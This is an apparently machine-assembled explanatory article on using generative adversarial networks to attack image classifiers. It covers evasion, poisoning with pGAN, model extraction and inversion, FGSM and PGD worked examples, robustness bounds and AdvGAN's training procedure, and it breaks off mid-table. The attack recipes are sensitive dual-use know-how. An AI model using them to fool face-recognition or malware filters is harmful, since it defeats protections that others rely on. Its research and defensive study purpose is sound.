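# Generative adversarial networks as tools for attacking machine-learning systems, and the defences against them

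## What a GAN is and what an attacker wants from one

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that learns from a collection of data, most often pictures, to produce new samples that look as if they came from that collection. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). They compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve.

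Researchers built GANs to make pictures, but a machine for producing convincing data also suits someone who wants to deceive another machine-learning model, such as a face-recognition system or a malware filter. How it can do so depends on how a GAN learns. Write $G$ for the generator, $D$ for the discriminator, $x$ for a real sample and $z$ for the random input. Training looks for a solution to

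$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real samples a high probability of being real, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated samples a low one. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the sum and $G$ to lower the second term, the only one in which $G$ appears. It alternates between one step for $D$ on a batch of real and generated samples and one step for $G$ on a fresh batch of random inputs. The correction for $G$ passes backwards through $D$, whose parameters determine which changes to the pixels would make the sample look more real. An attacker can add a classifier beside the discriminator and use the same procedure to steer the generator towards samples that the classifier gets wrong.

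For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated samples. Where real data are three times as dense as generated data, $D^*$ is 0.75. If the two distributions match, it is ½ everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than a coin toss. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the optimum of the game and that training reaches it, provided that the discriminator is optimal at every step and that each update changes $p_g$ directly. Real training changes the weights of a network instead, and Goodfellow later pointed out in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the convergence result does not carry over to that case.

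A GAN's generator may map many different inputs to nearly the same output, a fault called mode collapse. An attacker would then have only a handful of distinct attacks, which a defender could presumably learn to recognise. Training can also stall early, because a discriminator that confidently rejects everything the generator produces gives it almost no gradient.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaces the discriminator with a critic, a network that outputs an unbounded score. The critic's scores estimate the earth-mover distance between the real and generated distributions, which is the least total work (mass times distance) needed to turn one into the other. This distance shrinks smoothly as the distributions approach each other, even when they do not overlap, so the critic makes training steadier by supplying a usable gradient where an ordinary discriminator has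 saturated.

### The latent vector and the class label

The list of random numbers $z$ is the latent vector, and the set of all such lists is the latent space, which is usually much smaller than the space of samples. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) used 100 numbers to generate 784-pixel handwritten digits like those in MNIST, the dataset behind much of the early work in this field. Someone looking for a digit that fools a classifier can therefore search 100 numbers instead of 784. With a good generator, nearly every point in the latent space produces something that looks like a digit, whereas most combinations of 784 pixel values look like static. Nearby points also tend to give similar pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between latent vectors and obtained digits that changed gradually from a 1 into a 5. A plain GAN cannot convert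 a given picture back to its latent vector, so an attacker who wants to do that needs another network, called an encoder.

In a plain GAN, no part of the latent vector specifies which digit the generator will produce. Mirza and Osindero added that information by feeding a class label $y$ to both networks. The objective is the same except that $D(x, y)$ replaces $D(x)$ and $D(G(z, y), y)$ replaces $D(G(z))$.

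The discriminator now judges whether a sample is a plausible member of class $y$, so a perfect 7 generated under the label 3 counts as a failure. This helps an attacker, who must know the right answer to tell whether a classifier has made a mistake. The label given to the generator supplies that answer, as long as the sample matches the label. The first version performed worse than the GAN without labels, scoring 132 against 225 on a rough estimate of how well the generated digits covered the real ones (higher is better). Mirza and Osindero presented it as a proof of concept.

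*Generative Adversarial Networks* (Cai, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of privacy and security uses, describes two other ways to tie the class to the latent space. AC-GAN adds a classifier that must recover the label from each sample, and training rewards the generator when the classifier succeeds. InfoGAN rewards the generator for high mutual information between part of its input and its output, so another network can recover that part from the picture.

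Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for many tasks. Training adds noise to real images, and a network learns to remove it. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often dozens of times, whereas a GAN needs one pass. A diffusion model also accepts a class label or a written description, so an attacker can use it for most of the same purposes as a GAN, though each sample usually takes more computation. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025), Ye, Zhu and colleagues used newer generative AI to copy models, reconstruct training data and infer whether a given record was in a training set.

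### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that the target model, the model under attack, gets wrong although a person would not. The usual formal starting point comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an image of $m$ pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. Choose a wrong label $l$ and find the smallest perturbation $r$ that produces it:

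$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The perturbations were tiny but far more damaging than random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of digits until the digits were hardly readable, classification accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations about one-sixteenth as large, computed for the particular network, reduced accuracy to zero.

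Most later work turns the problem round. It fixes a budget $\varepsilon$ and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within that budget that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is), $\theta$ stands for its parameters, $y$ is the correct label, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Neither formula includes the person in the verbal definition. The bound replaces that person's judgement, on the assumption that nobody would rename an object because its pixels changed by less than $\varepsilon$. An unrestricted adversarial example, such as a whole new picture generated by a GAN, has no such bound, so somebody has to check what it shows.

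Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest way to make a bounded example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

An example classifier for three-pixel images computes the score $s = 4x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 - 1.2$ and labels an image "cat" when $s$ is positive. The image $x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.3)$, which does show a cat, scores 0.3, and a logistic function converts this to a 57% probability of "cat". The loss rises when the score falls, so an attacker lowers $x_1$ and $x_3$ and raises $x_2$. Changing each pixel by $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives the image $(0.5, 0.6, 0.2)$, which lowers the score to −0.6 and the probability of "cat" to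 35%. Raising all three pixels by the same amount would have made the classifier more confident that the image shows a cat.

The score moved by 0.9, which is $\varepsilon$ times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight ($0.1 \times 3 \times 3$). With 784 pixels and weights of the same average size, an $\varepsilon$ of just under 0.0004 would move the score by the same amount. The core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for adversarial examples is that many imperceptible changes add up because networks behave almost linearly.

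The iterated form, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge. On the three-pixel image with $\alpha = 0.06$:

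| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 57% |
| After step 1 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.24 | 44% |
| Step 2, before projection | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.18 | −0.78 | 31% |
| Step 2, after projection | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 35% |

PGD ends where FGSM did because the gradient of a linear score has the same signs everywhere. In a curved model, the sign for the third pixel might flip after the first step. PGD would then move that pixel back to 0.30, while FGSM would leave it at 0.20. Real networks are curved enough for this difference to matter. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This is evidence against the linear explanation that inspired FGSM, even though the attack works.

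The standard measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the target model gets wrong. FGSM reached 99.9% against a simple classifier of MNIST digits and 89.4% against a deeper network, both at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, which lets each pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this was acceptable because MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so the digits stay readable. The same change would be obvious on a photograph, so a success rate means little without the $\varepsilon$ used to obtain it.

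### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

Four attacker goals recur in this literature. One is evasion, in which the attacker gives a trained model an input that it misclassifies. Another is model extraction, in which the attacker sends inputs to somebody else's model, records the outputs and trains a copy on them. A generator can supply the inputs when the attacker has no suitable data. A third is model inversion, which targets the training data. The attacker uses a trained classifier to reconstruct what members of a class look like, such as a named person's face, and a GAN keeps the reconstruction looking like a face.

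Poisoning, the remaining goal, happens before the model is finished. The attacker adds harmful samples, which a GAN can generate, to the training data. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) presents pGAN, a system with a generator, a discriminator and a copy of the target classifier. The generator learns to maximise a weighted average of the discriminator's and the classifier's losses, so that its samples look genuine but harm a classifier trained on them. The weight sets the balance between stealth and harm. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), pGAN worked on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, when 20% of the training samples were poisoned, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy less than crude label flipping did. Label flipping isn't designed to avoid detection, so that comparison favours it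 when nobody inspects the data. Assuming that an attacker controls a fifth of the training set is also generous. Speed may be a better reason to use a generator. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) cites work in which a GAN produced poisoned samples more than 200 times faster than gradient methods.

How far an attacker gets depends on access to the target model, and the field distinguishes several levels:

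- White-box access means that the attacker can read the parameters and compute gradients. FGSM and PGD, as described above, need this.
- With semi-white-box access, the attacker needs the target model while training a generator and can do without it afterwards. AdvGAN, a generator that writes perturbations, is the usual example.
- Black-box access leaves the attacker with outputs only. Each input sent to the model is a query, and the reply may be a full list of scores or just the top label, which carries far less information.
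- At the bottom the attacker sends no queries at all. The attacker trains a surrogate model, attacks that, and hopes that the result also fools the target, a procedure known as a transfer attack.

Terms for an attacker's level of knowledge vary. In slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Apostol Vassilev uses three levels: full knowledge, partial knowledge ("gray-box") and no knowledge.

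Transfer is possible because different networks share some mistakes, but not all. Szegedy and colleagues computed examples against one digit classifier and tried them on others, and error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1% depending on the pair. Mądry and colleagues measured how much less effective attacks were without access to the model, using networks they had trained to resist attack. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. Their MNIST classifier kept 89% and 95%. The success rate in a white-box test is thus a poor guide to how well an attacker who can only guess at the model would do.

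### A GAN as the tool and a GAN as the victim

There are two literatures on attacks involving GANs. In the first, the GAN is the target. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) surveys these attacks. An attacker may craft a latent vector that makes a generator of portraits produce shoes, or work out from the generator's output whether a certain person's photograph was in the training set. In a doctoral dissertation, Hailong Hu developed ways to steal a GAN. In the second literature, which is the subject here, the attacker uses a GAN against a different model, usually a classifier. The two are easy to confuse because searching a GAN's latent space for a picture that fools a classifier involves much the same computation as trying to make a GAN misbehave.

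Bauer and Bindschaedler survey generative models of all kinds, treating them separately as instruments of attacks on machine learning and as targets of those attacks. They sort the attacks into evasion, poisoning and exploratory attacks, the last of which extract information and so include both extraction and inversion. Within evasion, they separate generators that produce a perturbation from those that produce the adversarial example itself, typically by searching the latent space near a normal sample.

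*Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a survey first published in 2023, covers only attacks that use GANs. It is organised around the threats GANs pose to machine-learning systems, why GANs suit certain attacks, what strategies attackers can follow, and which countermeasures can work. The older scheme is better for finding out which threats a given victim faces, but it leaves open whether the GAN was necessary, since attackers can also achieve every goal on its list without a generator. Bauer and Bindschaedler do name one advantage that GANs have over FGSM and PGD. Some defences work by detecting or removing a perturbation, and an image generated from scratch contains none.

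## Theory: why a generator could help an attacker

The absence of a perturbation helps an attacker only against defences that look for one. A generator should also be useful more generally, because it gives the attacker fewer numbers to search and keeps the search among inputs that resemble real data. In addition, if data come from a smooth generator, every classifier provably changes its answer close to many of its inputs.

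### Fewer numbers to search

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a generator that turns a latent vector of 64 numbers into a 784-pixel MNIST digit. Searching over the 64 latent numbers instead of the 784 pixels saves very little with white-box access, because one backward pass through the classifier gives the gradient for all the pixels at once. With black-box access, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from queries. The most direct method raises and then lowers each number in turn and compares the two scores, which takes 1,568 queries for the pixels of a digit and 128 for its latent vector. For a photograph of about 270,000 numbers, the size that Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) give in *AutoZOOM*, a single gradient would need about 540,000 queries.

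Methods that try random directions need fewer queries, but that number also grows with the dimension. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) proves that an optimiser with two function values per step needs a number of steps proportional to the dimension. The proof covers convex (bowl-shaped) functions, and a classifier's loss as a function of the generator's input is far from convex, so the twelvefold reduction in steps it suggests for digits is only a rough guide.

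Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, give a more informative result for an attacker who sees only the top label. The attacker starts from an image on the border between two labels and adds $B$ small random changes to it, one per query. Each reply shows on which side of the border the changed image lies. Averaging the changes, with a minus sign for those on the wrong side, gives an estimate of the gradient. If the attacker draws the changes from $n$ directions, the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient (1 for a perfect estimate, 0 for a useless one) approaches, for very small changes,

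$$c_n \, \rho \, \sqrt{B/n}.$$

Here $c_n$ is a coefficient between 0.64 and 1, and $\rho$ is the share of the gradient's length that lies within the $n$ directions. For a 784-pixel digit and 32 queries, leaving out $c_n$, this gives:

| Directions searched | $\rho$ | Similarity to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels | 1 | 0.20 |
| 64 directions that contain the whole gradient | 1 | 0.71 |
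| 64 directions that contain half its length | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 64 directions chosen at random | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Searching fewer directions chosen at random brings no gain, because the fall in $\rho$ cancels the benefit of the lower dimension. A small latent space therefore helps only if its directions line up with those in which the classifier is weak. Li and colleagues give the example of a photograph of 150,528 numbers, for which 100 queries give a similarity of about 0.02. According to the formula, searching a sixteenth as many directions that contain half the gradient's length doubles the similarity. They report about 0.06, which is more than the formula allows. The formula also assumes straight directions, whereas a generator's output bends as the latent vector changes, so it describes only small steps around one picture.

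Tu and colleagues ran the same attack with and without a network that expands a short list of numbers into a full-size perturbation. Searching the short list saved 35–40% of the queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at least 95% on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. Enlarging a small perturbation to the size of the image, with no training, also saved many queries, though fewer than the trained network did. Much of the benefit evidently comes from the smoothness of images and needs no generative model. A GAN may still help, since *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that an attack that takes its directions from a GAN or a similar network can estimate gradients better than methods with straight directions. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) reduces queries by taking promising directions from surrogate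 models.

A low dimension doesn't guarantee a small number of queries either. Zhao and colleagues draw 5,000 random latent vectors around the starting point, query the target model with each resulting picture, and widen the search radius by 0.01 if none succeeds. One round takes three times as many queries as measuring the gradient of all 784 pixels, although their method needs only the model's labels, while measuring the gradient needs its scores. Sixty-four dimensions are also far too many to search exhaustively, because testing just two values for each would mean 18 quintillion combinations.

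### Staying close to real data

The manifold assumption holds that meaningful images lie on curved surfaces, called manifolds, with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018, *Adversarial Examples*). Moving along the surface for the digit 7 changes the digit's slant or thickness, and moving to another surface may turn it into a 1. An off-manifold adversarial example lies off these surfaces, typically because it contains a faint pattern that a pen would not make. An on-manifold example is a plausible 7 that the classifier misreads.

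Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define the on-manifold kind with reference to the true data distribution $p$. For an image of class $y$ and a classifier $f$, the altered image $\tilde{x}$ must satisfy

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every } y' \neq y.$$

The second condition excludes a 7 that has really become a 1. Nobody knows $p$ for handwriting, so Stutz and colleagues also built a dataset with a known manifold by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. They made ordinary PGD examples with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and searched for the point on the manifold nearest to each one. This was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold almost at a right angle. The same held for real handwritten characters,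 where they approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

To find on-manifold examples, they trained a separate generator and encoder for each class, converted an image to its latent vector and followed the classifier's gradient in the latent space. The resulting examples had meaningful changes, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar, and were significantly harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples.

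Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold examples are ordinary generalisation errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new data, because such images could have occurred naturally. They support this by training classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that fooling a neural network with 98.7% accuracy took larger changes to the digits than fooling a random forest with 90.5% accuracy. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) also found that ordinary accuracy was associated with robustness in the latent space.

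Staying on the manifold is mostly a disadvantage for an attacker, because it means giving up the off-manifold weaknesses, which are more plentiful and which more training data does not remove. In return, the attacker gets an input that looks natural and that may get past a defence against off-manifold inputs, such as purification. Generalisation errors can still be harmful, because test error is an average over inputs that nobody chose and an attacker can pick the worst ones. Even a classifier that misreads only 1% of digits leaves plenty to pick from.

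The argument also depends on how closely the generator matches the real data, because its samples lie on its own manifold, which may be some distance from the real one. On Fashion-MNIST, the link between test error and the success of on-manifold attacks was weaker, and on photographs of faces, most of the supposedly on-manifold examples weren't very realistic.

### A limit on the robustness of every classifier

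Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that nature itself works like a generator. It draws a latent vector $z$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and a function $g$ turns it into the image $x = g(z)$. The function has to be smooth, which means that a short step in the latent space cannot change the image much:

$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \le \omega(\|z - z'\|_2).$$

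In the simplest case $\omega(t) = Lt$, where the Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that the image can change per unit of latent distance. Now take any classifier with $K$ classes, and let $C_i$ be the set of images to which it gives label $i$. Let $r_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the smallest change that leads from $x$ to another image from the generator with a different label. The theorem then gives a minimum for the fraction of images that a change of size $\eta$ or less can relabel:

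$$\mathbb{P}(r_{\text{in}}(x) \le \eta) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\Phi\left(a_{\neq i} + \omega^{-1}(\eta)\right) - \Phi(a_{\neq i})\right].$$

$\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $a$, and $a_{\neq i}$ is the value of $a$ for which $\Phi(a)$ equals the share of images not labelled $i$. The term $\omega^{-1}(\eta)$ converts the image change $\eta$ into a latent distance, which is $\eta/L$ in the simplest case.

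The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a region of the latent space has probability $\Phi(a)$, adding every point within distance $t$ of it gives a region with probability at least $\Phi(a + t)$, with equality only when the original region has a flat boundary. The proof applies this to the set of latent vectors whose images do not get label $i$, which has probability $\Phi(a_{\neq i})$. Enlarging this set by $t = \omega^{-1}(\eta)$ adds the vectors with label $i$ that lie within $t$ of another label, so those vectors have probability at least $\Phi(a_{\neq i} + t) - \Phi(a_{\neq i})$. Because the generator is smooth, moving this distance in the latent space changes the image by at most $\eta$. Summing these bounds over all labels gives the theorem.

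Suppose there are ten equally common classes. Each region of "other labels" then has probability 0.9, so $a_{\neq i} = 1.28$. Setting the sum to 0.25 gives the distance within which a quarter of the images reach another label. This requires $\Phi(1.28 + t) = 0.925$, so $t = 0.16$. A latent vector of 100 numbers has a typical length of 10, so a change of 1.6% of that length is enough to relabel a quarter of the images, whatever the classifier.

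The distance $t$ does not depend on $d$, while the typical length of a latent vector grows with $\sqrt{d}$. For a vector of 10,000 numbers, the change would be 0.16% of that length. The theorem thus predicts that vulnerability is greatest when the latent space is large, which is also when searching it takes the most queries.

Fawzi and colleagues compared the theorem with real classifiers on images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the size of change that is enough to change the classifier's decision for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical length of the latent vector or image. The second network was trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training.

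| Change measured in | Upper limit from the theorem | VGG network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 1.6% | 0.25% | 0.36% |
| Image, staying within the generator's output | 10% | 0.48% | 0.83% |
| Image, any change allowed | 10% | 0.023% | 0.20% |

Both networks were far more fragile than the theorem requires, so the theorem explains little of their weakness. In the table, an attack restricted to the generator's output needed a change about 20 times as large as an unrestricted attack did against the VGG network, but only about four times as large against the adversarially trained network. This small comparison suggests that a generator is a better choice against a defended model than against an undefended one.

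Another of their theorems concerns transfer attacks. If two classifiers disagree on a fraction $\delta$ of the images and no class is too common, a single change of size $\eta$ can alter the label both give an image with probability at least $1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\,e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2} - 2\delta$. With 5% disagreement and a latent distance $\omega^{-1}(\eta)$ of 2, this bound is 73%. But a distance of 2 is a fifth of the typical length of a latent vector when $d = 100$, so the change might well produce a visibly different picture.

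### Where the bound loses its force

The theorem covers any change of label, whether or not the new label is wrong. Even a perfect classifier has boundaries between its classes, and some of the changes covered turn a 3 into a genuine 8. Fawzi and colleagues accept that the bound would apply to people as well. They conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large latent space.

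Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested the smoothness assumption in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*. They estimated $L$ at 27 for a GAN trained on MNIST and found that the bound then guaranteed nothing for changes with a Euclidean length below 3.0, which is the length of a change that turns nine pixels from black to white. This is true of the theorem's simplified versions, but the full formula, with ten equal classes, still guarantees that a change of 3.0 can change the classifier's label for 18% of the images.

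They also proved a version that counts only real errors and uses a separate generator for each class. If a classifier already errs on a fraction $\alpha$ of each class, changes of size $\varepsilon$ raise its error to at least about $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \varepsilon/L)$. With $\alpha$ = 5% and $\varepsilon/L = 1$, accuracy under attack cannot exceed about 74%. Real values of $L$ made the limit much looser. On generated ImageNet pictures with $\varepsilon = 2$, it allowed 81.8% accuracy, while the best classifier reached 49.1%. Their sampling method underestimates $L$, so the true limit is looser still. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reached a compatible conclusion from real data, that geometry of this kind is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can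 exist when the data occupy small enough parts of the input space.

A smooth generator also has trouble representing separate classes. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) derives this from the same isoperimetric inequality. To reproduce two equally common Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1 and centres a distance $D$ apart, a generator needs $L \ge e^{D^2/8}$. For $D = 6$, $L$ must be at least 90. Fawzi and colleagues' formula then puts a quarter of the samples within a latent distance of 0.32 of another label. This allows an image change of 29, nearly five times the distance between the clusters, so the limit is useless. If training keeps $L$ small instead, the generator misses data. A GAN with $L$ held below 1, for example, concentrated on one of the two clusters. Diffusion models represented both, though not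 always in the right proportions, probably because they apply their network many times.

Fawzi and colleagues allow for an imperfect generator by adding the earth-mover distance between real and generated data to their limit on the average change needed. If a tenth of real images lie at least 5 units from anything the generator produces, the distance adds at least 0.5 to the limit.

Even a tight bound shows only that a nearby weak point exists. Suppose that a latent vector of 100 numbers lies 0.1 from a flat border. A step of length 0.16 is long enough to cross it, but in a random direction it does so only about once in 700 billion tries. A random step of length 1 crosses about one time in six, though it is ten times longer than necessary. A gradient would show the attacker which way the border lies, but an attacker without white-box access needs queries to obtain it. The attacker also needs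 a generator before sending any queries, and Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on 60,000 images from the same collection as the target model's data.

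## Laboratory tests of generators that write perturbations

FGSM and PGD compute new gradients for every image they attack. An attacker can instead train a network on many images to find changes that fool the target model. Once trained, the network produces a perturbation for any new image in a single pass. This is called an amortised attack, because the training is done once and each further example then takes very little computation. The network is still a generator, but its input is a real image instead of the random numbers used in an ordinary GAN.

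### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017) tried this without a discriminator in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*. Their network $g$ turns an image $x$ into an altered image $g(x)$, which the target model $f$ should assign to a class $t$ of the attacker's choice. For each training image, the quantity to minimise is

$$\beta \, L_2\big(g(x), x\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\, r(f(x), t)\big),$$

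where $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance. The first term keeps the altered image close to the original, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. The second term pulls the model's output towards $r(f(x), t)$, which is the output for the original image with class $t$ moved to the top. To construct it, Baluja and Fischer gave $t$ 1.5 times the highest probability and rescaled the list to sum to 1. Suppose a classifier gives a picture 70% for "3", 20% for "8" and 10% for "7", and the attacker wants a 7. The goal is then 54% for "7", 36% for "3" and 10% for "8". Leaving "3" in second place should take a smaller change than making the classifier certain of a 7.

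Training the generator requires no labels because the target model's outputs define the objective. The attack is semi-white-box because training requires the model's gradients, but generating perturbations afterwards does not.

On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained one network for each target digit. With the simplest architecture, lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the success rate from 69.1% to 95.9% but made the altered digits look less like the originals. They did not cap the change to any one pixel, so these rates are not comparable with success rates at a fixed $\varepsilon$.

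The networks had learned the weaknesses of one classifier. Networks that fooled it 82.5% of the time fooled four other classifiers only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time. One of the four, which had the same architecture and differed only in its starting weights, was fooled 15.7% of the time. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rate on the two remaining ones, from 15.7% to 34.7% on one and from 28.9% to 64.1% on the other.

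For ImageNet photographs, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, then a leading classifier. Networks that redrew the whole photograph made the classifier output the target class for 57% to 92% of images. For networks that wrote only a perturbation, the rate ranged from 0% to 86%, and they failed almost completely when the target class was "volcano". These networks had mostly learned to add the same pattern, such as a ghostly football, to every photograph. Baluja and Fischer suggested that a GAN discriminator might make the results more realistic.

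### AdvGAN's three losses

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) built a system with such a discriminator, AdvGAN, in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. The generator $G$ reads an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. The sum $x + G(x)$ then goes to both the target model $f$ and the discriminator $D$, and training looks for a solution to

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}.$$

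The first loss is for fooling the target model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x \, \ell_f(x + G(x), t).$$

The loss $\ell_f$ is low when $f$ assigns the perturbed image to the target class $t$. In the experiments, it was the highest score among the other classes minus the score of $t$, or zero if $t$ already scored highest. If a classifier scores a picture at 5.0 for "3" and 2.0 for "7", and the attacker wants a 7, the loss is 3.0. Once "7" scores highest, this loss is zero, and training can improve the picture through the other two terms.

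The second loss is the usual GAN objective with $x + G(x)$ as the generated sample:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big).$$

It penalises perturbations that make a picture look artificial. The discriminator sees one picture at a time and doesn't compare it with its original, so this loss allows a large change as long as the result looks real. (In practice, Xiao and colleagues used a variant with squared errors, which trains more steadily.)

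A hinge loss therefore limits the size of the perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big).$$

The loss is zero for any perturbation of length up to $c$. With $c = 3$, changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 adds no loss, because the length is 2.8. Changing them all by 0.3 gives a length of 8.4 and a loss of 5.4. Because the penalty applies to total length, it cannot guarantee a limit for any single pixel. The tests used a separate per-pixel limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10.

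*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019), a successor, spells out the order of the training steps. Applied to AdvGAN, it is:

1. Draw a batch of real images and have $G$ write a perturbation for each.
2. Keep $G$ fixed and update $D$ to tell the originals from the perturbed images.
3. Keep $D$ fixed, send the perturbed images through $f$ and $D$, and compute the three losses.
4. Pass the gradient back through both networks and update $G$. The weights of $f$ never change.

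The cycle then starts again with a new batch. After training, the attacker can discard $D$ and no longer needs $f$. The AdvGAN++ generator, however, uses features from a late layer of the target model, so the attacker still needs most of that model for every new image. With this change, the success rate against one CIFAR-10 network rose from 94.7% to 97.2%.

### AdvGAN's success rates and speed

In the semi-white-box tests, all against undefended classifiers, AdvGAN made two MNIST models assign the target class to 97.9% and 98.3% of digits. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 94.7% of images against a ResNet-32 and 99.3% against a larger Wide ResNet. It also succeeded on all 100 larger photographs tested against Inception-v3, changing no pixel by more than 0.01.

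The trained generator produced 1,000 examples in less than 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an optimisation attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which searches for a small perturbation separately for each image, took more than three hours. The generator was therefore over a million times faster than the Carlini-Wagner attack, but that attack is very slow. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.7 seconds for PGD in the same comparison, which makes the generator about seventy times faster than PGD.

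The speed advantage over FGSM is smaller on large photographs. *PAR-AdvGAN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to AdvGAN that applies its generator repeatedly, each time feeding it both the original image and the latest altered version. In attacks on Inception-v3, it produced 335.5 images a second, compared with 176.5 for FGSM and 5.5 for PGD.

These figures leave out training. Merrigan and Smeaton (2021) report the time taken by both training and generation in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*. Their generator took about 0.025 seconds per face, while Fawkes, a tool that computes a perturbation for each photograph separately, took 8 seconds. One epoch of training (a single pass through the training images) took 20 minutes, long enough for Fawkes to process 150 photographs. Training a generator therefore saves time only for someone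 with many images to alter.

### Whether the discriminator helps

Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the loss to see what each contributed. All three versions had the same limit of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST:

| Loss used to train the generator | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
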